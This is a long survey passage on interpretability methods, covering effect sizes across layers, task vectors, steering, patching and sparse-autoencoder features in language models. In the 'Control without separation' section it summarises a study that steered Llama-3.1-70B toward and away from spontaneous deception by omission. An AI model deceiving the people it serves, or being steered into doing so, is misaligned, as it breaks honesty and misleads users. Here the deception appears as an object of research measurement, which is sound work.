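Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, traced the gap between two groups of questions through the layers of Gemma 2-2B, a small open model with 26 layers. They asked it 50 questions about invented entities, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 about real ones. Along one direction that separates the groups, the gap at the last layer was 49.8. Feed-forward networks contributed 42.3 of this, mostly in the last eight layers, and attention contributed 7.5. But a probe separated the groups perfectly from layer 5, before most of the raw gap appeared. Some of the late growth must also come from longer vectors. Without the spread along the same direction, these numbers can't show whether the effect size, d, rose.

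### Inferring a task from examples

A prompt can specify a task by giving examples, without naming it. Given "dog: chien, house: maison, bread:", a capable model continues with "pain", the French word for bread. This is called in-context learning, or few-shot prompting. It is convenient for studying task representations because researchers can put the same query after examples of different tasks and end every prompt with the same colon.

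Hendel and colleagues proposed in 2023 that the model compresses such examples into a task vector, which later layers then apply to the query. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, write this vector as

$$\theta = h_\ell^{\text{few-shot}} - h_\ell^{\text{zero-shot}}$$

where both hidden states come from the last token at layer $\ell$, and the zero-shot prompt contains a query but no examples. Adding $\theta$ to the zero-shot hidden state simply replaces it with the few-shot one. The test is informative because the two prompts end in different query words. If the model now translates the zero-shot word correctly, the transplanted state must have carried the task and not just an answer.

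In 2024, Todd and colleagues introduced a variant called the function vector. Attention consists of several heads that work in parallel, each adding its own output to the residual stream. A function vector is the sum of the outputs of selected heads at the last token of a few-shot prompt. Researchers usually select the heads by disabling them one at a time to see which affect the answer most.

*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) gives a third definition of a task's vector, as the average hidden state for that task minus the average over all tasks, once the prompt is long enough to determine the task. The difference between two tasks' vectors is the difference-of-means direction, and its length is the numerator of the effect size d.

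Yan and colleagues computed these vectors for 12 word tasks, such as translating into French or giving the opposite, in 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. At every layer, they measured what share of a hidden state's squared distance from the overall mean lay in the space that the 12 vectors span. This share peaked between 0.51 and 0.70, at 41% to 71% of the way through the layers, and then declined towards the output. For tasks with unnatural rules, such as giving a word's first letter, it was at most 0.12 at the same layers in 11 of the models. In the twelfth, Gemma-3-4B, it was 0.41 for the unnatural tasks and 0.38 for ordinary prose, so the space was not specific to the 12 word tasks in that model.

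At each model's best layer, a five-way readout of the task was close to chance after one example, at least 97% accurate after four, and perfect after 20. But models with a larger task share did not perform the tasks better. After subtracting the value for ordinary prose, the share had a correlation of −0.63 with the models' median accuracy. Llama-3-8B gave the right first token only 8% of the time in the median task, although the readout identified its task perfectly and nothing in the geometry indicated such low accuracy. The low score may partly reflect how the tokenizer splits the answers.

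### Why the task share falls in late layers

The task component's share can fall because the component shrinks or because everything else grows. Yan and colleagues' experiments with small transformers trained from scratch suggest one way everything else can grow. In one experiment, each sequence came from one of three loaded dice. In another, it came from one of three Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend on the current one. Yan and colleagues split the differences between the average hidden states into a part due to the task, a part due to the current symbol, and an interaction, which is an effect of the symbol that differs between tasks.

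The interaction never exceeded 1.3% with dice, but with Markov chains it rose from under 0.1% at the first layer to 51% at the last. This matches what prediction requires, since the next roll depends only on which die is in use, while the next symbol of a chain depends on both the chain and the current symbol. The interaction averages out within each task, so it increases the spread around the task means without moving them. It can therefore lower d in the late layers even if the gap between those means is as large as before.

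Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed a similar pattern when it was given a series of statements that a persona would or would not make and then had to classify another one. As evidence about the persona built up, the layer 12 hidden states for all the test statements moved towards the same point. At layer 32, the hidden states had split by whether the upcoming answer was "Yes" or "No".

Yan and colleagues also showed that the task vectors affect predictions in the small models. They replaced the task part of the hidden state with a random mixture of the three vectors and checked whether the output matched the same mixture of the three tasks' predictions. For Markov chains, the mismatch (a Kullback–Leibler divergence) fell from 0.23 without the intervention to 0.06 with it. They did not run this test on the pretrained models.

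### Early and late task vectors

Yang and colleagues tested pretrained models, but they trained their vectors instead of extracting them. They added a vector to the last token's hidden state at one layer and adjusted it by gradient descent until the model gave correct answers without any examples. At the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the trained vectors averaged 83% accuracy over seven datasets, compared with about 38% for Hendel's task vectors and 37% for function vectors. Prompts with eight examples scored just under 80%.

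A vector's effect depended on the layer where it was added. With film reviews, a vector added at layer 8 of 32 changed little at first, and the hidden states moved towards the words "positive" and "negative" only several layers later. A vector added at layer 24 had that effect immediately. Multiplying a late vector by the unembedding matrix gave words related to the task, but an early vector gave unrelated words. The researchers approximated the later layers' effect on each vector as a rotation followed by a stretch. The rotation was large for early vectors and shrank with depth.

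The direction that carries a task can therefore change between layers even while d stays constant, which fits the low similarity Henry found between early and late directions. An early direction may also have no effect if researchers apply it in a late layer, because too few layers remain to rotate it. Extracted vectors stop working beyond a certain depth, and earlier researchers concluded that later layers could no longer use them. The trained vectors still worked at those depths, though less well than in early layers. However, training finds any vector that the later layers respond to, which may not be one that the earlier layers normally produce.

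Much of the information in these vectors may be about which answers are possible. The vector trained on one true-or-false dataset, SNLI, gave 46% accuracy on another, RTE, but at most 1.3% on the other five datasets, which have different answers. In the running example, arithmetic and translation could likewise separate in late layers because one task calls for numbers and the other for French words.

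### Few-shot prompting and fine-tuning in 2024

A model can also learn a task through fine-tuning, which changes its weights. Doimo, Serra and colleagues, in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2024), compared few-shot learning with fine-tuning on 9,181 multiple-choice questions from 57 school and university subjects. At each layer, they clustered the last-token hidden states and compared the clusters with the subjects and the answer letters, A to D. Their measure, the adjusted Rand index, is 0 when the match is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

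In Llama-3-8B, five examples in the prompt raised the match with subjects from below 0.27 to 0.82, with the peak at layer 3 or 4. Fine-tuning instead sharpened the clusters by answer, in the second half of the model, where the match reached about 0.25, compared with less than 0.05 for few-shot prompts. The change between the two halves came near layer 17 of 32. (Lad and colleagues' account of inference in four stages also has a switch near the middle, from building features to predicting tokens.)

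The early subject clusters may come largely from shared text. The researchers took their examples from a set with only five per subject. If they matched the examples to the subject of the question, as is usual for this benchmark, all the questions on a subject followed the same five examples, and the last token could attend to them from the first layer. The late-layer contrast was weaker in the much larger Llama-3-70B, where few-shot prompts reached 0.35 to 0.40 for answers and fine-tuning reached about 0.45.

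### Ablation, patching and steering

To test whether later layers use a difference between categories, researchers change the hidden state at one layer and let the model continue from there. With $\hat v$ for a direction scaled to length 1, the three common interventions are:

| Intervention | Hidden state after the change |
|---|---|
| Ablation | $h - (h\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v$ |
| Patching | All or part of the hidden state from another prompt |
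| Steering | $h + \alpha\hat v$, for a chosen strength $\alpha$ |

Ablating a direction may leave the output unchanged even when the model uses the information, because other directions or tokens may carry it too. Ablation can also change the output merely by damaging the hidden state, so researchers compare it with removing random directions. Patching keeps the values realistic, but it isolates the property of interest only if the two prompts differ in nothing else. Steering can push a hidden state further than any real prompt would, so its success shows that later layers can respond to a direction, not that they normally do.

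*Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025) used patching to find the depth at which Llama models start to carry out an instruction. The study took pairs of nearly identical prompts, replaced selected activations at one layer for one prompt with those from the other, and counted how often the answer flipped. The replacements changed answers up to a certain layer, but mostly did not beyond it.

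*Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) reports the reverse. The researchers recorded a model's activations during long dialogues about research plans with another model, which played a partner at one of four levels of expertise. A probe read the partner's expertise best in the early layers, and its accuracy fell to near chance before the network's midpoint. Patching the expertise difference into the layer where the probe did best barely changed a fixed readout in a late layer. Patching the same difference in past the midpoint had more than ten times the effect, and the difference reached the readout almost completely.

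The choice of token could explain why the two studies disagree. An instruction's own tokens stop mattering once attention has copied the relevant information from them to later tokens. Some of the increase in *Encoded Early, Used Late* is also expected, because a change made closer to the readout passes through fewer layers that could rotate or cancel it. Results from a random control matched for content suggest that this is not the whole explanation. The evidence comes from one model and synthetic dialogues, and the effect was measured on an internal readout, not the text the model wrote.

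### Separation without control

Galeone and colleagues found that Gemma 2-2B invented an answer to about 70% of the questions about nonexistent entities, although its hidden states separated those questions perfectly from the others. Steering along the difference-of-means direction produced fewer refusals, whereas it should have produced more if refusals depended on that separation.

They also built two directions from the unembedding matrix. The detection direction runs from confident first words, such as "The" and "Paris", to cautious ones, such as "Unfortunately". The refusal direction runs from words like "Yes" to words like "cannot". The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.12, and it ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across four models. The paper presents this as consistent evidence that detection and control are separate.

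Overlap between the word lists can explain most of that number. "I" and "The" have the same role in both lists, while "It" has opposite roles. If the words' vectors were equally long and otherwise unrelated, this overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11. It would also explain why the value barely changes between models, or between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma. The difference-of-means direction doesn't have this problem, and its cosine with the refusal direction was −0.06.

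Removing the detection direction left the next-token prediction essentially unchanged. For "Norlandia", the model still predicted "Nor", the start of the name. This is weaker evidence than it seems that later layers don't use the representation. The two directions that separate the questions almost perfectly are nearly perpendicular, so removing one leaves the other in place.

Output format gave the opposite result. When asked for JSON, Gemma always wrapped it in code-block markers. A single direction distinguished wrapped from unwrapped output, and adding it at layers 20 to 25, the last six, removed the markers every time, which none of 100 random directions did. But this direction is the difference between the output vectors of the two competing first tokens, so adding it that late was almost certain to work. The researchers also computed a direction from activations with and without the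 markers, and it was nearly perpendicular to the first. Galeone and colleagues therefore conclude that the angle between two directions can't predict whether steering will work.

They partly closed the gap by tilting the detection direction 15 degrees towards refusal. On 30 subtler invented facts, refusals rose from 13% to 60%, with one false refusal among 55 real questions. The tilt may have added little, because every angle from 0 to 90 degrees did about equally well on an easier set, and they did not test the untilted direction on this harder one.

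### Control without separation

Directions can also steer a model strongly when they come from a token position where a probe predicts the behavior poorly. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B scenarios with an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so. A probe at the last prompt token predicted whether the answer would be deceptive with an AUROC of only 0.60, compared with 0.98 on the answer's own tokens. Yet directions from the last prompt token worked best for steering. Adding such a direction raised deception by omission from 50 to 88 on a 100-point scale scored by another model, and subtracting it lowered the score to 14.

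This combination is possible because a probe has to classify single prompts, while a steering direction is an average over many. Under the normal assumption, an AUROC of 0.60 corresponds to a d of about 0.4, so the two groups overlap heavily. With enough prompts, their means can still be estimated precisely, and so can the direction between them. The same reasoning might explain how an expertise difference could have a large effect past the midpoint, even though a probe can't detect it there. In Luikham's study, though, the probes and the steering directions came from different layers as well as different token positions.

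Researchers therefore can't choose a layer or token for an intervention by taking the one with the highest d. Henry's ablations support this, since they changed predictions no more at a concept's peak than at matched layers elsewhere. Separation is still related to control, however. Yang and colleagues cite two 2025 studies in which task vectors worked better when a task's hidden states were easier to distinguish from those of other tasks.

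### Whether different tasks rely on different components

Two tasks can be far apart in activation space and still rely on the same parts of the model. Attribution methods test this by estimating how much each part contributes to the correct answer. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) applied one such method to Mixtral 8x7B on three tasks: arithmetic, identifying a text's language and naming capital cities. Each of the model's 32 layers has eight feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that selects among them for each token. The researchers disabled many combinations of the 256 experts and calculated each expert's average contribution over those combinations, known as its Shapley value.

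In the first six layers, the same experts mattered for all the tasks. In the remaining layers, experts' contributions were similar for tasks within a domain but not between domains, and arithmetic relied most on the middle layers. This is consistent with shared early processing and specialised later processing. However, removing one expert in the first layer cut average accuracy by 16%, from a baseline of 88%, and an outlier this large could by itself produce much of the correlation between tasks in the early layers.

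Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, looked at single neurons in the feed-forward networks of six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks from four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical prompts with different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". Patching every neuron separately would take far too long, so they used an approximation called attribution patching:

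$$\text{attribution}_i = \left(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right)\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i}$$

Here $z_i$ is the neuron's activation, and the derivative measures how strongly $\mathcal{L}$, the model's preference for the correct answer, depends on it. A neuron scores highly if its activation differs between the two prompts and that difference affects the answer.

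Han and colleagues selected the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. Two tasks in the same domain shared an average of 12.9% of the neurons selected for either, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Replacing the values of one task's top neurons with their values from the alternative prompts reduced accuracy by 25.9 percentage points on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. The effect was weakest for social reasoning (7.9 points within the domain and about 2.0 outside it), where it fell just short of statistical significance.

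The overlap between domains was 3.0%, far above the roughly 0.05% expected by chance for two sets of neurons of that size. Within-domain overlap was 5.4 times the between-domain overlap for the top 0.05% of neurons, but the ratio fell to 1.4 when the researchers included the top 5%.

Tasks in one domain share vocabulary, which could make their neurons overlap. Han and colleagues found that similarity in the prompts' wording and meaning did not fully account for the overlap. They also tested GPT-2 small, which can represent the vocabulary but fails the reasoning tasks. It showed only a weak division (a d of 0.37 for the difference in overlap, against at least 0.68 in each large model), and nearly all of it came from the language tasks. Shared prompt vocabulary is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result. Shared answers are harder to rule out, because arithmetic tasks all call for numbers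 and some of their common neurons may simply make number tokens more likely.

The domains relied on mostly different neurons in the same middle and late layers, except that language also had important neurons in early layers. A curve of d over depth can't show that domains use different neurons within a layer, because it gives only one value per layer. Attribution, however, misses neurons that only mark the category. A neuron that is equally active for "86 + 15" and "86 + 16" and inactive for every translation request would have a very large d between arithmetic and translation but an attribution score of zero.

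## Single neurons and sparse features that separate categories

Researchers can also compute Cohen's d for individual units, for instance to look for neurons that respond to arithmetic problems but not to translation requests. They record every neuron's activation on both sets of prompts, compute d for each neuron and rank the neurons by it. They often call the top ones specialists. Projecting onto a direction gives one effect size per layer, whereas this method gives thousands, each for a unit that researchers can inspect, switch off or amplify. In a small study, however, the best of thousands of units will have a sizeable d by chance.

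### Choosing personality neurons to edit

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DPN-LE*, used a per-neuron d to change the personality that Llama-3-8B-Instruct shows in its answers, without retraining it. For each of the Big Five traits, they gave the model 1,000 questions preceded by a description of someone high in the trait, and the same number preceded by a description of someone low in it. At the last token, they recorded the 14,336 neurons in each layer's feed-forward network and computed

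$$d_i = \frac{\Delta_i}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\sigma_{i,\text{high}}^2+\sigma_{i,\text{low}}^2\right)}}, \qquad \Delta_i = \bar a_i^{\text{high}} - \bar a_i^{\text{low}}$$

Here $\bar a_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of neuron $i$'s activation in each group.

Editing a neuron may have little effect even if its d is large. If its mean activation is 0.02 in one group and 0.01 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.005, d is 2, but shifting the neuron by 0.01 will probably not change the output. Zheng and colleagues therefore kept neurons with an absolute d above 0.8 only if their raw difference $\Delta_i$ was also among the largest 0.5%. While the model wrote its answers, they added $\gamma\Delta_i$ to each selected neuron to strengthen the trait or subtracted it to weaken the trait, where $\gamma$ scales the shift.

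Zheng and colleagues' method changed about 1,400 neurons per trait, while an earlier method, NPTI, changed tens of thousands. With the best strength for each trait, GPT-4o rated the expressed personality at 9.11 out of 10, compared with 9.43 for NPTI and 8.69 for describing the desired personality in the prompt. The method also reduced the model's arithmetic performance less than NPTI did. On GSM8K, a test of school word problems, the unedited model scored 75.4%. Zheng and colleagues' method lowered that score by 10.3 points when it strengthened a trait and 5.1 when it weakened one, while NPTI lowered it by 16.0 and 40.8. However, Zheng and colleagues ran this test at a strength of 0.8, where the personality rating was only 8.02, so some of the advantage comes from a weaker intervention.

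The effect-size threshold barely changed which neurons were selected. At layer 12, between 21% and 41% of all neurons passed the 0.8 threshold, depending on the trait. In the cases Zheng and colleagues examined, it removed only 1 to 4% of the neurons with the largest raw differences, so they would have edited nearly the same neurons without computing effect sizes. For a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they lowered the threshold to 0.3 because its activation differences were weaker, yet a larger share of its neurons passed 0.8 (40% on average, compared with 29% in Llama).

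This many neurons pass because the two sets of prompts contain different personality descriptions, and the last token can attend to them. A neuron that responds to words like "outgoing" and "talkative" would get a large d for extraversion even if it didn't affect the model's behavior. The 1,000 prompts in each group also draw on only 80 descriptions, so they are not 1,000 independent samples.

### Sparse autoencoders

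The usual objection to single neurons is that one neuron can respond to several unrelated patterns. Researchers try to get around this with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that they train to rewrite each hidden state using a few units, called features, from a much larger set. *BehaviorBox* (2025), which uses one to find the kinds of text on which two language models perform differently, gives the equations in their plain form. Applied to a hidden state $h$, they are

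$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder turns $h$ into a long list of feature activations $f$, and the function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero. The decoder rebuilds the hidden state as $\hat h$, a sum of one fixed direction per active feature. Training makes $\hat h$ resemble $h$ and keeps most of $f$ at zero, either by penalizing the total activation or by allowing only the $K$ largest activations to be nonzero. For GPT-2 Small, whose hidden states have 768 coordinates, a commonly used set of autoencoders has 24,576 features per layer. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides autoencoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

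Researchers normally train a separate autoencoder for each layer, so feature 100 at layer 6 and feature 100 at layer 8 are unrelated. A feature has a value at every token, as a hidden state does, and some researchers use its maximum over the prompt instead of its average or its value at the last token.

### When most activations are zero

Cohen's d works poorly for features that are silent on most prompts. Take a feature that fires with the same strength on a share $p$ of the target category and never fires on the other. If the target category supplies a share $w$ of all the prompts, then in a large sample

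$$d = \sqrt{\frac{p}{w\,(1-p)}}$$

| Share of target prompts on which the feature fires | d, equal groups | d, target category is 1 in 18 prompts | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.55 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.2 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 4.2 | 12.7 | 0.95 |
| 99% | 14.1 | 42.2 | 0.995 |

All the spread comes from the target prompts on which the feature does not fire. As these become rare, the denominator of d approaches zero and d rises sharply. With 100 prompts per category, d is about 14 for a feature that fires on 99 of the target prompts and about 6 for one that fires on 95. A difference of four prompts can therefore more than halve d, while the AUROC barely changes. In practice, activation strength also varies, and a single very strong activation can inflate the standard deviation enough to lower d.

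Unequal group sizes make the problem worse. If the larger group's activations are all zero, they lower the pooled standard deviation, so the same feature has a d three times as large when its category supplies one in 18 prompts as when it supplies half of them.

### The "black box" series

A series of three posts on the forum LessWrong applied sparse autoencoders to texts from different categories. The first, *A black box made less opaque part 1*, used GPT-2 Small at layers 6, 8, 10 and 11 and seven categories, including Python code, mathematics and conversational English. It chose specialist features by counting the texts inside a category on which a feature's activation reached 5.0 and subtracting the number of such texts outside it.

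Peak activations were roughly two to three times higher at layer 11 than at layer 6, and the most active feature for each category changed at every layer. The post suggests that the model materially changes how it encodes the text. But the features at different layers come from different autoencoders, so their index numbers would change even if the encoding stayed the same. Larger activations also make the fixed cut-off of 5.0 easier to reach at later layers, which complicates comparing specialists across layers.

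Two bugs distorted this comparison in early drafts. The code first included the padding used to make all texts equally long, which diluted the activations. After that was fixed, five categories had specialists at layer 6 and all seven had them by layer 11. This apparent emergence with depth was caused by the second bug: the code averaged the hidden states over tokens before passing them to the autoencoder, which produced vectors unlike those the autoencoder was trained on. Once this was also fixed, all seven categories had specialists from layer 6 onwards.

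*A black box made less opaque part 2* tested whether specialists respond to a text's topic or to its form. It used 688 texts in 241 matched sets, covering seven topics. Most topics came in three forms. A simple subtraction, for example, appeared as "8-3", "Eight minus three" and "Three less than eight". The posts call this a test of syntax, but the forms differ at least as much in vocabulary and symbols as in grammar. The specialists from the first post mostly failed to respond to the new texts, even on the same topics, except when the texts contained distinctive symbols such as emojis and mathematical operators.

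The third post, *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, repeated the comparison with Gemma 2 9B, at layers 23, 30, 37 and 41 of its 42. It took the top five specialists for each form and compared the lists for every pair of forms within a topic, which gives 19 pairs. The measure of overlap was the Jaccard similarity, the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either:

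$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Two lists of five that share one feature score 1/9, or 0.11, and two that share two score 0.25.

| | GPT-2 Small | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean Jaccard similarity between forms of one topic | 0.151 | 0.181 |
| Pairs of forms with no specialist in common | 6 of 19 | 7 of 19 |
| Mean Cohen's d of specialists | 5.11 | 7.22 |
| Overlap among the 20 most active features | 18.9% | 60.3% |

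Specialists therefore mostly follow form, though topic has some influence. Two random lists of five features would almost never overlap. Even if both lists came from the roughly 1% of features that are active on a typical text in GPT-2 Small, their expected Jaccard similarity would be about 0.01. In that model, the verbal and prose versions of simple sums had the same top specialist, while the symbolic version had a different one. The shared specialist could equally be a detector for number words or for arithmetic.

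The d values don't show whether a feature responds to form or to topic. Each form is compared only with texts on other topics, not with other forms of its own topic, so a feature that responds to all mathematics can score as highly as one that responds only to symbols. The values are also hard to compare with those of other studies, because each form has about 34 texts and its comparison group has roughly 585, which is the one-in-18 case in the table above. In that simplified case, a d of 5.11 corresponds to a feature that fires on 59% of its target texts, and a d of 7.22 to one that fires on 74%. Both values are also inflated because the specialists were chosen using the same texts on which their d was measured.

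The texts grouped by topic when all features were compared. In GPT-2 Small, the average cosine similarity was 0.50 between different forms of the same topic and 0.14 between topics. For Gemma 2 9B, the third post gives 0.83 and 0.70 in its summary but 0.93 and 0.80 further down, a gap of 0.13 either way. It attributes the smaller gap to denser activations, since 7 to 38% of Gemma's features respond to any given text. The series interprets the results as evidence of two tiers of features, a few strong ones that detect form and many weaker ones that together carry meaning. But shared words could also produce this grouping. Two of the forms in the social media topic are nearly identical except for the emojis, and the pseudocode repeats most of the variable names in the code. The second post calls its topics a coarse stand-in for meaning.

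The grouping by topic appeared at all four tested layers of GPT-2 Small but only at the last one in Gemma 2 9B. The earliest tested layer lies about halfway through each model, so the experiment can't show where topic first becomes visible. The third post reports moderate confidence that the results apply to other models.

Some of these form detectors affect the output. Removing the Spanish specialist at layer 37 of Gemma changed the most likely next token for 11 of the 12 Spanish prompts, and removing GPT-2's German specialist at layer 10 changed it for 7 of the 12 German prompts. Removing the specialists for formal English had almost no effect at any layer.

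### Inserting a few words into ordinary text

Neurons and features that seem specific to a more abstract category, such as reasoning, may respond only to the words that usually accompany it. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* by adding those words to texts that contain no reasoning.

They first selected features in the usual way, by comparing reasoning text with ordinary web text. The reasoning text came from two sources, step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems and reasoned answers to general questions. They took 1,000 texts from each of the three sources, cut them to 64 tokens, and scored each feature on a text by its maximum activation over the tokens. At each layer, they ranked the features by Cohen's d between reasoning and web text and kept the top 100. The average d of these features was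 between 0.68 and 1.04, depending on the model, layer and reasoning source. Earlier studies had treated such features as signs of reasoning.

For each feature, Ma and colleagues then listed the tokens that activated it most strongly. They inserted a few of these tokens, typically three, into each of 500 web texts and compared the feature's activation on those texts with its activation on 500 unaltered texts. They tried eight ways of inserting the tokens, including placing them at the start, scattering them and adding short phrases, and kept the one with the largest effect. The table gives the average of that effect over the 100 features and the number of features with no meaningful response (a d below 0.2 or a p-value of 0.05 or more).

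| Model and layer | d from insertion, mathematics | d from insertion, general questions | No response, mathematics | No response, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 17 | 1.27 | 0.98 | 21 | 17 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 55 | 44 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 27 | 1.04 | 0.70 | 25 | 36 |
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 17 | 1.40 | 1.08 | 10 | 21 |
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 22 | 1.41 | 0.91 | 10 | 22 |
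| Gemma-3-4B, layer 27 | 1.47 | 0.76 | 11 | 28 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 23 | 41 |

The average effect was above 0.5 in all 14 configurations and above 1.0 in six. In eight of the 14, it was larger than the average d between reasoning and web text, which was the basis for selecting the features. Adding three words to a web page doesn't turn it into reasoning, so a feature that responds this strongly to them can't be a reliable sign of reasoning. The effect showed no consistent trend with depth.

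Choosing the best of eight insertions explains little of this effect, since with 500 texts per group it would add only about 0.09 by chance. A more serious concern is that the comparison texts had no words inserted, so some of the response could come from disrupting the text. Inserting random words into the comparison texts would have shown whether it did. The effect was much smaller in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, where the average was between 0.21 and 0.29 and about half of the features did not respond. Llama-3.1-8B was closer to the main results, at 0.91 and 0.61.

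Selecting features by other measures made little difference. When Ma and colleagues ranked the features of Gemma-3-4B at layer 22 by AUROC or by how much more often they fired on the mathematics texts, at least 95 of the top 100 responded to inserted words, compared with 90 under Cohen's d. The top 100 features for mathematics and the top 100 for general questions shared only 11 to 32 features, depending on the model and layer. If the features tracked reasoning in general, the two lists should have overlapped much more.

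### The features that did not respond

Ma and colleagues ran a second test on up to 20 of the remaining features in each configuration, 248 in all. They used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to propose what pattern each feature detects, based on the texts that activated it. They then used the model to write texts that had the pattern but no reasoning, and to rewrite the reasoning texts without the pattern while keeping their meaning. They counted a text without reasoning as a counterexample if it activated the feature to more than half of the feature's maximum on reasoning text, and a rewritten reasoning text as one if activation stayed below 5% of that maximum.

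None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and neither did any of the 117 from the three additional models. One feature in Gemma-3-4B responded to passages in which a model plans its answer, with phrases such as "I needed to" followed by "then" or "next". It responded just as readily to directions for hikers crossing a mountain pass, and it stopped responding to the planning passages when Gemini reworded them.

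This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the insertion test. Gemini both wrote the counterexamples and made the final judgment. The search for each feature stopped after three counterexamples of each kind, or after ten rounds of up to ten candidates, and few features of any sort would survive that. It is also debatable whether instructions that explain what to do first, and why, contain no reasoning.

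Ma and colleagues also amplified the top three mathematics features at layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. The two lowest scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that the intervention damaged the model. The drops are therefore weak evidence about whether the features represent reasoning.

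### Why sparsity favours word cues

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why sparse autoencoders should pick up words more readily than reasoning. They model the hidden state for a reasoning text as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a recurring cue, such as the word "wait", and $g$ is everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next. This second part has an average squared length of 1, spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions. Even if the autoencoder has a feature for every direction, a sparsity penalty of strength $\lambda$ shrinks each activation by $\lambda/2$ and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that.

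Suppose the two parts are equally strong, with $a = b = 1$, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The cue's activation drops from 1 to 0.75, so the cue keeps 56% of its squared length. The rest keeps 42% on average if it is spread over four directions. If it is spread over 100, a typical activation is 0.1, which is below the cut-off of 0.25, and the rest keeps 0.2%.

So a lack of single reasoning features doesn't mean the model has no representation of reasoning. That representation could be spread over many features, or a feature could respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning. Ma and colleagues rule out neither possibility. Switching to the difference-of-means direction wouldn't help in this example, because the varied part averages to zero and so that direction would also point along the cue.

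### Features selected for stability

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) selects task features by how often they are active instead of ranking them by d. It uses four tasks that the model must infer from examples in the prompt, and records the features at the last token before the answer. To qualify, a feature must be active on at least 90% of the prompts the model answers correctly. It must also be active on at least 90% of the queries in at least 90% of the groups of related prompts. Between 4 and 78 features qualified, depending on the task and the type of autoencoder.

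This rule excludes features that respond to one particular query word, which can easily rank at the top by d. But it doesn't compare the task with other tasks, so a feature that fires on a colon at the end of every prompt would also qualify. The study therefore also checks how many features the tasks share, and removes features to see whether performance drops.

The features that fire most often on a task may not be the ones that produce the answer. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* trained sparse autoencoders at the layers where its probes for spatial tasks worked best, and found that 3 to 5% of the features were spatially selective. Different families of spatial tasks shared only 12 to 18% of these features. Across languages, the features that fired most often on the same tasks partly overlapped, but the features that contributed most to the model's predictions overlapped substantially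 less.

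## Accounts of where word form gives way to meaning

Most researchers expect a model's first layers to reflect the wording of a text and some later layers to reflect its meaning. They disagree about where the change happens and whether it happens at the same depth in every model. In the fixed-order account, layers progress from surface form through syntax to meaning, so meaning should be clearest near the last layer. In the middle-peak account, meaning is clearest around the middle, and later layers shift to predicting the next token. In the model-dependent account, where meaning is clearest depends on architecture, training and task, with no general pattern.

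The choice between the fixed-order and middle-peak accounts affects how to read a curve of Cohen's d across layers. Suppose d between arithmetic and translation prompts rises in the last quarter of a model. Under the fixed-order account, the rise may occur because the model represents the prompts' meaning only in those late layers. Under the middle-peak account, it more likely occurs because those layers are preparing two different kinds of answer.

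### A fixed order from form to meaning

The fixed-order account comes from studies of BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT is an encoder, so each token can attend to tokens on both sides, and the model learns by filling in hidden words. GPT-2, Llama and most of the other models discussed so far are decoders, which attend only to earlier tokens and learn by predicting the next one.

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, trained probes for the steps that older language software performed in sequence. The steps appeared across BERT's layers in the same order: parts of speech, grammatical structure, names of people and places, who did what to whom, and finally which expressions refer to the same thing. Jawahar and colleagues (2019) placed surface features in BERT's lower layers, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. Li and Subramani describe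 this order as well established for early transformers.

To place a task at a depth, Tenney and colleagues let a probe read a weighted average of all the layers and learn the weights $w_\ell$, which are positive and sum to 1. Apart from an overall scaling factor,

$$h_{\text{mix}} = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} w_\ell\, h_\ell, \qquad \text{centre of gravity} = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell\, w_\ell$$

They also trained a series of probes, each of which could read only the layers up to $\ell$. If $A_\ell$ is that probe's score, the expected layer is the average depth at which the score improves:

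$$\text{expected layer} = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\,(A_\ell - A_{\ell-1})}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} (A_\ell - A_{\ell-1})}$$

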